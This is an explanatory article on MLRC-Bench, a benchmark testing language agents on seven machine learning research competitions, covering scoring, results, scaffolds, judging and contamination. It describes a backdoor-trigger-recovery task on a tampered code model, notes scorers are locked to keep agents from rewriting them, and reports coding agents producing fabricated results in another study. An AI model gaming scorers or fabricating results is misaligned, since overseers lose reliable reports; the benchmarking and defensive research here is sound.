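# MLRC-Bench (2025): Can Language Agents Solve Machine Learning Research Competitions?

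## What is MLRC-Bench, and how does it score an agent?

MLRC-Bench is a benchmark that measures how well AI systems do machine learning research. Researchers at the University of Michigan, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois at Chicago published it in April 2025 and presented it later that year at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. It reuses seven research competitions from conferences held between 2022 and 2024. An AI system works on the same problem as the human entrants did, starting from a simple method that already runs. The score is the percentage of the gap between that method and the best human entry that the system closes. The best system in the original paper closed 9.3% of the gap on average.

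In most machine learning competitions, the organisers publish a problem, some data, a numerical measure of success and a baseline, which is a simple working method for entrants to beat. Teams submit their own methods. The organisers score these on test data the teams have not seen and rank them on a public leaderboard.

MLRC-Bench tests language agents. A language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs a program called a scaffold to act as an agent. The scaffold gives the model a task and a list of actions, carries out the action the model chooses, returns the result and prompts it for the next one. The experiments in the original paper use MLAB, a scaffold from an earlier benchmark called MLAgentBench. MLAB has the model write out some reasoning before each action. The model can list files, read them, edit and run scripts, undo edits and submit a final answer. A benchmark result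 therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and the same model could do better or worse with a different scaffold.

### Why use conference competitions?

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) created *MLRC-Bench* because they were dissatisfied with the two usual ways of testing AI research agents. Some systems, such as the AI Scientist (2024), take a project from an idea to a finished paper. There is no reliable baseline for comparing such papers, so people or language models judge their quality subjectively. For example, in *MLR-Bench*, a different benchmark despite the similar name, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had language models grade the output on 201 tasks drawn from conference workshops. Other tests, such as OpenAI's MLE-bench, borrow contests from Kaggle, a website for public data-science competitions. These are scored objectively, but an agent can often do well by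 carefully applying a known algorithm, so the scores don't show whether it can come up with a new one.

Conference competitions seemed suitable for a benchmark because researchers in the field consider their problems open, and their leaderboards supply a baseline and a human result for comparison.

Zhang and colleagues divide a machine learning project into four stages: finding a problem, proposing a method, designing the experiments and writing the code. MLRC-Bench covers only the method and the code. The competition organisers have already chosen the problem, the data and the measure of success, and making those choices is a large part of ordinary research.

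The main score measures only how well a method works, so an agent that found and adapted a suitable published technique would score the same as one that invented an equally effective method. The claim that the benchmark tests for new ideas therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

### The seven tasks

To choose the tasks, the team screened recent competitions in machine learning, language processing, data mining and computer vision against three criteria. First, a task had to require a new method and not be solvable by brute force, such as an exhaustive search over settings. Whether a task meets this criterion is a matter of judgement. Second, it had to be non-trivial, meaning that running a standard algorithm on the new dataset or rewording the prompt to a language model would not solve it. Third, it had to be feasible, with public starter code, data splits and evaluation procedures,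 and manageable computing requirements.

The runtime limits in the table apply to the agent's finished method when it runs on the test data. They do not limit how long the agent may work.

| Competition | Venue | Metric | Runtime limit | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM merging | NeurIPS 2024 | Accuracy, ROUGE | 1 hour | 48 GB |
| Backdoor trigger recovery | NeurIPS 2024 | REASR, recall | 0.5 hour | 48 GB |
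| Temporal action localisation | ECCV 2024 workshop | Mean average precision | 0.5 hour | 16 GB |
| Rainfall prediction | NeurIPS 2023 | Critical success index | 0.5 hour | 48 GB |
| Machine unlearning | NeurIPS 2023 | Forgetting quality, accuracy | 0.5 hour | 16 GB |
| Next product recommendation | KDD Cup 2023 | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.5 hour | 16 GB |
| Cross-domain meta-learning | NeurIPS 2022 | Accuracy | 3.5 hours | 16 GB |

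Two of the tasks are about language models. In LLM merging, entrants receive several models, each trained for its own speciality, and must combine them into one generalist that does well on hidden tasks. ROUGE measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference text. In backdoor trigger recovery, a code-writing model has been tampered with so that certain short phrases make it produce malicious code. Entrants know the malicious code and must find the phrase that triggers it, which can be at most ten tokens (word fragments) long. Recall measures how close the recovered phrases are to the true ones, and REASR measures how often they trigger the malicious code. Entrants develop their method on five known pairs of phrase and code, and the final test uses tens of secret pairs.

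Three of the tasks involve images or video. Temporal action localisation means naming each action in a short video and marking when it starts and stops. Rainfall prediction uses one hour of satellite images to produce rain maps at 15-minute intervals, on a grid about six times finer than the input. The task description that agents receive gives the forecast horizon as eight hours in one place and four in another, but the 32 maps it requires cover eight hours. Cross-domain meta-learning requires a program that can learn a new image classification task from one to twenty examples per class, in fields as different as ecology and manufacturing.

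In next product recommendation, the method takes what a customer has viewed in a session and lists the 100 products the customer is most likely to turn to next. It earns 1 if the right product is first, 1/2 if it is second, and 1/10 if it is tenth. Machine unlearning comes from privacy law, which lets people ask a company to remove their data. Entrants must alter a trained image classifier so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain pictures, while staying accurate on everything else.

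Zhang and colleagues write that they mainly chose competitions from the preceding year, partly so that language models would not have memorised the winning solutions. However, only three of the seven competitions in their table are from 2024.

### What happens in one trial

In the machine unlearning task, for example, the agent starts with a written description of the problem and a folder of code adapted from the competition's starter kit, which includes a working baseline. MLRC-Bench rewrites all seven starter kits to a common layout, so that a single command runs any method on either the development data or the test data. Experimenters can also give the agent a human idea, which is a summary of what the best entrants or later papers did.

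The development data for this task are CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The agent must write a function that takes a trained classifier, the pictures to forget and the pictures to keep, and returns an altered classifier. It may edit only the contents of a folder called "methods". The scoring scripts are read-only and the test data are hidden, to keep the agent from raising its score by rewriting the scorer or looking up the answers.

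The agent then repeatedly edits its method, runs it on the development data, and reads the score or error message. The benchmark software saves a snapshot of the code after every change and records the development score whenever the agent runs a method. At the end of the trial, the software picks the snapshot with the highest development score, which may not be the last one, and runs it on the hidden test only once.

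The unlearning test also switches from CIFAR-10 to photographs of faces, which the classifier sorts by age group. A method that suits CIFAR-10 may therefore not work on the test.

The team used each competition's original test set where possible, sometimes by submitting to the competition's online leaderboard. Otherwise, they split the available development data into new development and test sets. If the code for the top human solution was available, they reran it on the new test set so that human and agent scores would come from the same data.

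In each trial, an agent has at most 50 steps (one action each) and five hours on a single GPU, the kind of chip that does most machine learning computation. The limits for rainfall prediction are 100 steps and ten hours. The agent must use its steps to explore the repository, write a method, fix bugs and try improvements. Each agent makes eight separate trials at each task, and Zhang and colleagues report the best of the eight results.

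### The score

Accuracy on image sorting and the critical success index for rain are not comparable numbers, so the benchmark converts each raw result to a common scale, which the team calls relative improvement to human:

score = 100 × (agent − baseline) ÷ (top human − baseline)

The baseline scores 0 and the top human solution scores 100. An agent that beat the top human would score above 100, though none did in the original experiments.

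On machine unlearning, the baseline's raw score is 0.0609 and the top human's is 0.0985, according to Inspect Evals' *MLRC-Bench*, an independent reimplementation. The gap is 0.0376, which makes the top human 61.9% better than the baseline. An agent's method that is 3.5% better than the baseline has a raw score of about 0.0630. Its gain of 0.0021 is between 5 and 6 percent of the gap, and the published table lists 5.6 for such an entry. A method that is 58.6% worse than the baseline has a raw score of about 0.0252. Its loss of 0.0357 is nearly as large as the gap, and it scores −94.7.

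The formula sets no lower limit on scores, so a method with a raw score of zero on unlearning would score about −162. The headline figure is a simple average over the seven tasks, so one result of −94.7 lowers it by 13.5 points.

The conversion also gives the same relative gain very different scores on different tasks. On backdoor trigger recovery, the top human beat the baseline by 621%, against 62% on unlearning. An agent that improves on the baseline by 10% therefore scores about 16 points on unlearning and fewer than 2 on backdoor triggers. This is defensible, because a weak baseline is easy to improve on and the human result gives some idea of how much room there was. But a reader who doesn't know the task can't tell from a score how much the agent improved on the baseline.

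For some analyses, Zhang and colleagues sort results into bands. They count a trial as a success if it closes at least 5% of the gap, and they call results from 5% to 50% "notable gains" and results of 50% or more "near human-level". The threshold for success is low in absolute terms. On the unlearning task, a method meets it by beating the baseline by about 3%.

MLRC-Bench also reports two secondary measures that do not affect the main score. The first is runtime, which includes any training the task involves and the time taken to produce answers. The second is the number of lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines, as a rough measure of simplicity. The team reports both as a percentage change from the baseline and treats lower as better. They admit that line count is an imperfect measure and suggest that more innovative methods may be more complex, so a longer program could reflect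 either sophistication or bloat.

### Has the benchmark grown?

Zhang and colleagues describe MLRC-Bench as a dynamic benchmark. They plan to add competitions from new conferences and retire old ones once scores level off near the top. A fixed set of competitions would become less useful over time, because winning solutions circulate online and end up in the training data of later models, and agents may eventually solve the tasks.

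There is no sign that they have done either. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026), a survey by a separate group at the University of Macau, still describes seven competitions. Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry, *MLRC-Bench*, also has seven tasks, and Inspect Evals names the same seven, although it leaves out rainfall by default because the data could not be downloaded. The missing updates matter because, in the original paper's comparison table, the promise of continual updates is the only feature that separates MLRC-Bench from RE-Bench, an earlier set of research-engineering tasks from the evaluation group METR.

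## How did the 2025 agents do, and where did they fail?

Zhang and colleagues tested five language models in the MLAB scaffold, and none came close to the best human entrants. The models were Google's gemini-exp-1206 (later renamed Gemini 2.0 Pro), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. All five date from 2024 or January 2025. The table gives each model's best score from eight trials, on a scale where 0 is the baseline and 100 is the top human solution.

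| Competition | Gemini | Llama | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall prediction | 43.1 | 31.5 | 47.5 | 25.1 | 14.6 |
| Backdoor trigger recovery | 12.9 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 39.9 |
| Machine unlearning | 5.6 | 6.2 | −18.0 | 3.6 | −94.7 |
| LLM merging | 5.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 |
| Next product recommendation | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Temporal action localisation | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
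| Cross-domain meta-learning | −1.1 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| **Average** | 9.3 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 4.2 | −5.2 |

The abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings, where Zhang and colleagues published the final version, keeps the 9.3% figure.

Twelve of the 35 results reach the 5% that counts as a success. Ten of those are on rainfall and backdoor triggers, where every model succeeded, and the other two are Gemini's and Llama's on unlearning. The two scores of 5.0 on LLM merging don't count because they are rounded up from just under 5%. No result reaches 50%. Ten of the 35 are below the baseline, even though each result is the best of eight attempts and an agent could have scored about 0 by submitting the baseline unchanged.

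Claude has the lowest average because of one score, −94.7 on unlearning. It also has the best or joint best score on four of the seven tasks, so the averages are a poor way to judge which model was the strongest researcher.

The agents made almost no progress on three tasks. The top human entry beat the baseline by 285% on temporal action localisation, 305% on meta-learning and 413% on product recommendation. The best agent's gains were 2% on localisation and 12% on recommendation, and no agent beat the baseline on meta-learning. Four models have exactly the same meta-learning score, which would be unlikely if each had developed its own method. They probably ended up with the same method, perhaps one that came with the starter code.

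### Why rainfall and backdoor triggers went better

Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o did well on the rainfall task because similar solutions are easy to find online, such as variants of U-Net, a neural network design from 2015. U-Net shrinks an image in stages to capture the broad layout, then enlarges it again, using shortcuts to carry fine detail from the first half of the network to the second. This suits a task that turns satellite images into rain maps. GPT-4o's method roughly doubled the baseline's raw score, while the top human entry roughly tripled it. If the explanation is right, an agent can get nearly halfway from the baseline to the best human entry on this task with a published design, so a high rainfall score is weak evidence that it can invent methods.

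On the backdoor trigger task, the baseline was so weak that almost any sensible method would beat it by a wide margin. It uses GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which searches for a phrase by repeatedly swapping tokens and keeping the swaps that make the target output more likely, but its guesses on this task were close to random. Claude's method was 248% better than the baseline, but the top human entry was 621% better, so Claude closed only 40% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry. Claude's method was also long and slow.

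### Two methods that failed

Zhang and colleagues publish the code for two failed methods, which show different kinds of mistake.

In the LLM merging task, o3-mini had to combine two specialist models with the same architecture. The baseline merges them by taking the mean of each pair of corresponding parameters, the numbers that make up a model. The agent proposed taking the median instead, which it described in its code comments as a robust way to combine models. The result was slightly worse than the baseline.

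The median is useful when there are many values and a few are extreme. With only two values, *a* and *b*, the ordinary median is halfway between them, which is also the mean. The agent's idea could therefore not have improved on the baseline even if the code had been perfect. But the code calls the median function in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and for an even number of values that function returns the lower of the middle two. The merged parameter was therefore

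min(*a*, *b*) = (*a* + *b*)/2 − |*a* − *b*|/2

which is the baseline's value minus half the difference between the two models. Every parameter on which the models disagreed came out too low. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method failed because a median varies more than a mean when there are few models. That is true of three or more models, but it doesn't explain a merge of two.

It is unclear which model made the coding mistake. According to Inspect Evals, the original set-up used another OpenAI model, o1-mini, to edit scripts. All five agents could use o1-mini this way, so the gaps between their scores may understate how much the models differ in coding ability.

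Claude's failed method for machine unlearning was more sophisticated. Training normally adjusts a classifier's parameters, θ, in the direction that reduces its error, or loss. Claude's program first does the opposite on the pictures to forget, making two passes over them to increase the loss. It then trains normally on the pictures to keep, for five passes, to repair the damage. Leaving out two standard refinements, the updates are:

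- **Forgetting:** θ ← θ + 0.0001 × ∇L(forget)
- **Repair:** θ ← θ − 0.01 × ∇L(keep)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the method failed because it pursues each goal in a separate phase, without regard to the other. They suggest balancing both goals at every update, but they did not test this. The step sizes in the code fit their explanation, since those in the repair phase are a hundred times larger and could undo much of the forgetting.

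Two other causes are likely. A classifier that had never seen the forgotten pictures would still sort many of them correctly, so a method that raises the error on them can overshoot the target. Claude's method may also have suited the CIFAR-10 pictures better than the faces used in the test. In at least one of Claude's eight trials, its method beat the baseline on CIFAR-10 and then fell below it on faces. The same happened to GPT-4o. Claude's code handles the different data format of the face pictures, but it uses the same step sizes and number of passes for both datasets.

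### Did better ideas help?

An agent can fail because it has a poor idea or because it can't turn a good idea into working code. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write code for ideas from two outside sources. The human ideas were the summaries supplied with the benchmark. The AI ideas came from OpenAI's o1 using CoI-Agent, a system that arranges published papers into chains of successive developments to help a model think of the next step.

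| Competition | GPT-4o alone | With human ideas | With AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall prediction | 47.5 | 12.3 | 39.4 |
| Backdoor trigger recovery | 10.4 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Machine unlearning | −18.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| LLM merging | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Next product recommendation | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Temporal action localisation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Cross-domain meta-learning | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
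| **Average** | 5.4 | 3.5 | 7.1 |

Adding human ideas lowered average performance, while adding AI ideas raised it. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding ideas doesn't consistently improve performance.

A second experiment seems to contradict this. It measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, where success again means closing at least 5% of the gap. If *c* out of *n* trials succeed, the usual estimate is

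pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. For example, if one trial in eight succeeds, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@4 is 50%. On this measure, Zhang and colleagues found that good ideas clearly raised GPT-4o's success rate over several attempts, and that human ideas helped more than AI ideas.

Both findings can be true because the table averages the best gain on each task, while pass@k counts how often a trial passes a low threshold. Suppose one agent scores 47 in one of eight trials and 0 in the rest, and another scores 12 in four of eight trials and 0 in the rest. The first agent has the better entry in the table, but its pass@4 is 50%, compared with 99% for the second.

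Similarly, GPT-4o had a lower average with human ideas than without them, but it passed the success threshold on three tasks instead of two. Its best rainfall result fell from 47.5 to 12.3 with human ideas. That drop alone took 5 points off the average, but 12.3 is still a success. Its best unlearning result rose from −18.0 to 6.8 and became a success.

Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the score dropped on the rainfall task. A winning entrant's method may be harder to program than a standard U-Net, so an agent that tries it may get a worse result. The drop could also be due to chance, since each score is the best of eight trials.

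MLRC-Bench also tested whether a fixed number of trials is better spent on more ideas or on more attempts at each idea. CoI-Agent supplied four ideas for each task, and GPT-4o made eight attempts at each idea. Success rates were similar for eight attempts at one idea, four attempts at each of two ideas, and two attempts at each of four ideas. The team thinks further attempts add little once the agent has a good idea, and suggests that a search guided by the results so far might make better use of them.

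When given a summary of the best human methods, GPT-4o closed only 3.5% of the gap. It fell below the baseline on LLM merging and stayed below it on meta-learning. This suggests that GPT-4o's main weakness was implementing ideas rather than coming up with them, at least within a limit of 50 steps on most tasks. The experiment used only one model, and a stronger programmer might have gained far more from the same ideas.

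### What the agents spent their steps on

The records of Gemini's trials also point to problems with implementation. Zhang and colleagues analysed all 56 trials, eight for each task. In 11.5% of steps, the agent called a tool with the wrong arguments, often because it had made up a parameter name. At that rate, the agent would waste about six steps of a 50-step trial.

Gemini fixed only 17.2% of the errors that came up while running code. Zhang and colleagues measured this by having a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, read what the agent did after each error and classify it as fixing the problem, trying and failing, or moving on. Gemini was best at fixing errors caused by running out of GPU memory, although those fixes took the most steps. It never fixed a value error, a runtime error or an assertion error. These typically mean that a setting is invalid or that blocks of data have incompatible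 shapes, both common problems in machine learning code.

More errors did not always mean lower scores. The rainfall task had unusually many invented arguments and missing files, yet it was Gemini's best task. It allowed twice as many steps and twice as much time, so the agent had more chances to recover. On meta-learning, Gemini made relatively few errors but still didn't beat the baseline.

GPT-4o also sorted the steps on the other six tasks into seven stages of work. Gemini spent the early steps listing and reading files, then moved quickly to writing code and debugging. It spent very few steps analysing the problem or generating ideas. It rarely undid a change, and in many trials it submitted an answer without much tuning or comparison of alternatives.

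The count of steps spent on ideas is probably too low. Each step can have only one label, but an agent in MLAB can plan in the text before an edit or a file request. An agent that thought carefully about a method while starting to write it might therefore appear to have done no analysis. The labels also come from language models, so all of these proportions are approximate.

The Inspect Evals team saw similar behaviour when it reran the benchmark with GPT-4o. An agent must run its method successfully on the development data at least once to receive a final score, and Inspect Evals reports that many attempts never did. Those that received a score were often scored on the baseline, because it was the last method the agent had run. GPT-4o and o3-mini usually submitted as soon as they had implemented their first approach. GPT-4o's best results in the rerun beat the baseline on only one of six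 tasks, LLM merging, with a score of 2.0, compared with four of the same six in the original experiments.

In the trials that did continue, Zhang and colleagues tracked the development score, runtime and program length through successive versions of each method. GPT-4o and Claude gradually improved their scores, while the other three models levelled off after a few versions. Runtime and code length kept growing for all five models, without matching gains in performance. A better method may justify some of the extra runtime, as with Claude's slow but relatively successful backdoor search.

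Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents refine their solutions too much, but they also found that Gemini often submitted too early. An agent could have both problems if it kept adding to a program without running the experiments that would show which additions help.

### Can a language model recognise a good method?

Running every method on a hidden test is slow and expensive, so many evaluations of AI research use a language model to grade an idea or a paper instead, an approach called LLM-as-a-judge. MLRC-Bench made it possible to compare these grades with measured results.

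Zhang and colleagues told the agents to comment their code in detail, then had o1 read the code for each method and summarise the idea behind it. o1 also graded each method from 1 to 5 on validity, clarity, rigour, generalisability and innovativeness, and the researchers warned it against giving uniformly high marks. In one version they gave o1 only the summary and the task description for grading, and in another they also gave it the code.

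The team compared these grades with the test results using Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two scales rank the same items. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between innovativeness and effectiveness was −0.06. The other correlations between o1's grades and measured performance were weak too, and leaving out the code made little difference. Many methods that did worse than the baseline received favourable grades. The five agents' grades also overlapped too much to tell which agent was better.

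The near-zero correlation for innovativeness does not prove that o1 is bad at judging novelty, because a method can be new and still fail, and no human experts graded the same methods for comparison. The weak correlations for validity and rigour are stronger evidence against o1 as a judge, because those qualities should have some connection to whether a method works.

The sample also made a strong correlation hard to find. On several tasks, nearly all the best scores were within a few points of the baseline, so the judge had little difference in quality to detect. Small differences in the ranking may have been mostly noise. Grades on a five-point scale also produce many ties. A judge that could not rank a set of mostly weak methods might still tell a weak method from an excellent one. The only judge was o1, which worked from summaries it had written itself.

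Chen and colleagues had more success with a different automated judge, which uses several language models and a detailed marking guide. It agreed closely with expert reviewers about the quality of AI research. This agreement does not show that the judge can predict test results, since the experts may not be able to predict them either. In the same experiments, coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. MLRC-Bench avoids this problem by running the final method itself.

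## How far can the 9.3% figure be trusted?

The 9.3% average is good evidence that the agents of early 2025 were far behind the best human entrants. It is much weaker evidence that Gemini was the best of the five models, because dropping a single task or changing the scale can alter the ranking. The first and last rows of the table below come from Zhang and colleagues, and the other three are recalculated from their published scores.

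| Average | Gemini | Claude | GPT-4o | Llama | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven tasks (published) | 9.3 | −5.2 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Without rainfall prediction | 3.7 | −8.5 | −1.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Without machine unlearning | 9.9 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Negative scores counted as 0 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| Raw gain over the baseline, % (published) | 25.0 | 31.9 | 20.6 | 18.3 | 11.5 |

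Gemini's 9.3% average comes mostly from one task, so it doesn't show modest progress on most of them. Gemini did fairly well on rainfall prediction, which contributes 43.1 of its 65.1 total points, or about two thirds. Without that task, its average falls to 3.7. Gemini also made some progress on backdoor trigger recovery, which supplies most of the remaining points, but it achieved little on the other five tasks, where it averages only 1.8.

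Without machine unlearning, Claude's average rises from −5.2 to 9.7, almost level with Gemini's 9.9. This doesn't mean the task should be excluded, because Claude's −94.7 on it was the best result in eight trials and is hard to blame on one unlucky run. But if every method below the baseline scored 0, as though the agent had submitted the baseline unchanged, Gemini would lead Claude by only half a point.

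Claude's average raw improvement over the baseline is 31.9%, compared with 25.0% for Gemini. That lead also comes from one task, backdoor trigger recovery. Without it, Claude's average is −4.1% and Gemini's is 15.7%. The averages in Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue match the mean of the two scales, which puts Gemini first and Claude second.

Seven tasks are also a small sample. If they had been drawn at random from all suitable competitions, Gemini's average would have a standard error of about 6 points, so a different seven could easily have given an average of 4 or 15.

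The gap between agents and the best humans remains after all these changes. The best result from any of the five models on each task, which amounts to the best of 40 trials, still averages only 14.5. The results therefore support the claim that these agents performed far below the top human entrants, but not a firm ranking of the models.

### The best of eight trials

Reporting the best of eight trials raises the scores. Zhang and colleagues do not publish the average trial, so the size of the increase is unclear, but a similar benchmark gives a rough idea. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) measured how often agents would have won at least a bronze medal in 75 past Kaggle competitions. OpenAI's o1-preview did so in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt at each and 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o's rate rose from 8.7% with one attempt to 17.0% with six. A medal rate is not the same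 as an average gain, but a typical Gemini trial probably closed much less than 9.3% of the gap.

The way MLRC-Bench picks the best trial is also generous. Zhang and colleagues use development scores to choose which version of a method counts within a trial, but they use hidden test results to choose the best of the eight trials. Someone using an agent on a new problem would have no such results and might pick a worse trial.

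The human entrants had a similar advantage in at least one competition. In the contest behind the temporal action localisation task, each team could make up to 30 submissions in the test phase, at most two a day (Heyward, Carreira and colleagues, *Perception Test 2024*, 2024). An agent had eight trials, each with a single run on the test.

### A few hours against several weeks

The agents had far less time than the humans. On most tasks, eight trials totaled at most 40 hours, and an agent could not carry what it learned from one trial to the next. Each trial used one Tesla V100 or Quadro RTX 8000, GPUs from 2017 and 2018.

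The unlearning competition ran for 80 days, from 11 September to 30 November 2023. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,338 people took part in 1,121 teams. The Perception Test organisers released the test set two and a half months before the deadline, and the competition drew 123 teams and 680 submissions across seven tracks, including action localisation. The winners of either competition may have worked for only a small part of the time available.

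Time limits can decide who wins such a comparison. In METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, every AI agent beat the human experts on the RE-Bench tasks when both had two hours. With eight hours, the humans overtook the best agent, and they kept improving when given more time. The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the humans, but most barely improved on the starting point.

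The agents in MLRC-Bench therefore probably would not have caught up with more time alone. When Chan and colleagues raised GPT-4o's limit from 24 to 100 hours, its medal rate increased from 8.7% to 11.8%. Better hardware made little difference. The rate was 9.1% with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and in the logs they checked, the agent never tried to use the second GPU. In MLRC-Bench, the 50-step limit may have mattered more than the five-hour limit, especially for agents that wasted steps on errors.

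The benchmark also compares agents with the single best entrant, a much higher standard than a typical researcher's performance. If the scores of all attempts came from the same bell curve, the best of eight would average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,121 about 3.3. The real contest was probably less intense than this suggests, since the 1,121 unlearning teams made only 1,923 submissions in total. Still, closing 9.3% of the gap does not mean having 9.3% of a researcher's ability. An average entrant might also have scored close to the baseline, but MLRC-Bench does not report where the average entrant would fall.

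Measuring agents against the winner instead of another strong team made little difference on action localisation. The Perception Test's baseline scored 0.156, the runner-up 0.518 and the winner 0.550, so the runner-up would score 92 on MLRC-Bench's scale. By these figures, the winner beat the baseline by 253%, but Zhang and colleagues list 285%, so the benchmark's reference scores must differ somewhat from the competition's. If only the baseline differs, MLRC-Bench's baseline scores about 0.143. The best agent's method would then score about 0.146, which is below the competition's baseline of 0.156.

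The winner may also have used resources that the agents could not. Heyward and colleagues report that the winning team kept the baseline's basic model, ActionFormer, but fed it video and audio features from four other pretrained models. The agents started with a supplied set of features, and their finished method had to run within half an hour on a 16 GB GPU. Those limits might have made it impractical to extract new features from thousands of test videos. Part of the gap on this task may therefore reflect access to better components rather than better ideas.

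### How much did the scaffold matter?

Using MLAB as the scaffold may have lowered the scores more than the time limit did. Chan and colleagues ran the same version of GPT-4o in three scaffolds, and its medal rate varied more than tenfold. The project's public leaderboard, *MLE-Bench*, has slightly different figures but ranks the scaffolds in the same order.

| Scaffold, all with GPT-4o | Medal rate in the paper | Medal rate on the leaderboard |
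|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 8.7% | 8.6% |
| OpenHands | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| MLAB | 0.8% | 1.6% |

AIDE is a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions. It searches a tree of programs by changing promising ones, and keeps prompting the model for improvements until it runs out of time or has produced 500 versions. MLAB and OpenHands are general-purpose scaffolds that let the model decide when to stop. Chan and colleagues found that both often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, although the model was instructed to use the full 24 hours. MLAB also tended to open files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window.

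The difference was mainly in the quality of the entries, which were much better with AIDE. GPT-4o made a valid submission in 55% of attempts with AIDE and 44% with MLAB. A medal rate can exaggerate differences in quality, because a small improvement may take an entry over the threshold, but MLAB also did badly by an easier standard. GPT-4o beat the median human entrant in 1.9% of attempts with MLAB, compared with 14.4% with AIDE.

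Zhang and colleagues explain in a footnote that they did not use AIDE because it expects a single-file solution and tabular output, while MLRC-Bench requires edits across a code repository and outputs such as images and tensors (multidimensional arrays of numbers). They call its tree search promising but leave the careful adaptation it would need to future work. This is a reasonable explanation for leaving out AIDE, but not OpenHands, which is general-purpose and also beat MLAB on MLE-bench. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that testing only MLAB is a limitation and expect better tools and training to improve results substantially.

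The 9.3% is therefore a result for Gemini in MLAB, and the same model might have scored considerably higher in a scaffold that kept it working and compared its attempts. The MLE-bench figures cannot show how much higher, because MLE-bench's Kaggle problems often reward the repeated small improvements that AIDE was designed to find, and MLRC-Bench's tasks may reward them less.

### An independent rerun

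The Inspect Evals reimplementation is part of the UK AI Security Institute's public collection of benchmarks. The table below compares the best results the reimplementation's developer got using GPT-4o with the original results. The averages are recalculated.

| Competition | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, Inspect Evals |
|---|---|---|
| LLM merging | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Backdoor trigger recovery | 10.4 | −0.3 |
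| Temporal action localisation | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| Next product recommendation | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Cross-domain meta-learning | −4.9 | −2.9 |
| Machine unlearning | −18.0 | −3.4 |
| **Average of six tasks** | −1.6 | −1.1 |

The averages are close only because the differences on individual tasks cancel out. GPT-4o's one success on these six tasks was a score of 10.4 on backdoor triggers. The rerun did not reproduce that score or the model's large failure on unlearning. The developer suggests that some models in the original study may have completed a task by chance in only one of eight trials.

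The most important gap in the rerun is the rainfall task, which supplies two thirds of Gemini's total. The rerun does not check this task because its data is missing, and Inspect Evals does not expect the original team to restore it.

Several differences mean that this is not an exact replication:

- Inspect Evals saves no snapshots, so it scores whichever method the agent tested last, not the one that did best on the development data. Its developer thinks this matters little in practice.
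- OpenAI has withdrawn o1-mini, the original script editor, so Inspect Evals uses the newer o4-mini, which may write better code.
- Inspect Evals does not report how many trials it ran or which version of GPT-4o it used, so its best results may come from more or fewer than eight attempts.
- The developer had to repair the set-up files or scripts for several tasks, including conflicting software packages in LLM merging and a faulty configuration file in machine unlearning.

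The developer also ran the original code twice on temporal action localisation and saw nearly identical agent behaviour. This is some evidence that the reimplementation is faithful, but from only one task. The reimplementation's results support the finding that GPT-4o in MLAB made little progress on these six tasks. They cannot confirm or refute the 9.3% figure, which is another model's result.

### Could the models have seen the solutions?

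A benchmark is contaminated if a model's training data included its solutions or discussions of them. The model could then score highly by reproducing a known method rather than devising one. MLRC-Bench is at risk because all seven competitions ended before Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments, and organisers often publish the winners' methods. Triantafillou and colleagues analysed the top unlearning entries in June 2024, and Heyward and colleagues described the winning localisation method that November.

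Zhang and colleagues reply that although most competitions require top teams to submit reports, the teams' code may not be public. This makes a model less likely to copy a complete solution, but the model could still learn the main idea from a report. They also propose regularly replacing old tasks with new ones, but the seven tasks have not changed.

Contamination probably did little to raise the 2025 scores. GPT-4o's average fell when Zhang and colleagues gave it summaries of the best human methods, so a vague memory of those methods is unlikely to have helped it much. The agents also made almost no progress on meta-learning, the competition that had been public the longest. The rainfall competition may be an exception, since similar solutions were easy to find online.

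Chan and colleagues tested for contamination on MLE-bench by measuring the probability GPT-4o's base model assigned to the text of each competition's web page and its five most popular discussion posts, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. These probabilities did not correlate with GPT-4o's performance. Chan and colleagues also rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise, and the medal rate fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%. However, MLRC-Bench uses different competitions, and Chan and colleagues make no guarantee about future models.

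The risk is greater for newer models. Their training data may include more discussion of the winning methods, and stronger coding ability could help them make more use of a partly memorized idea than GPT-4o could. MLRC-Bench may itself add to the risk, because its summaries of the best human methods could end up in training data. A model could then use the winning approach even when an experimenter chooses not to provide it.

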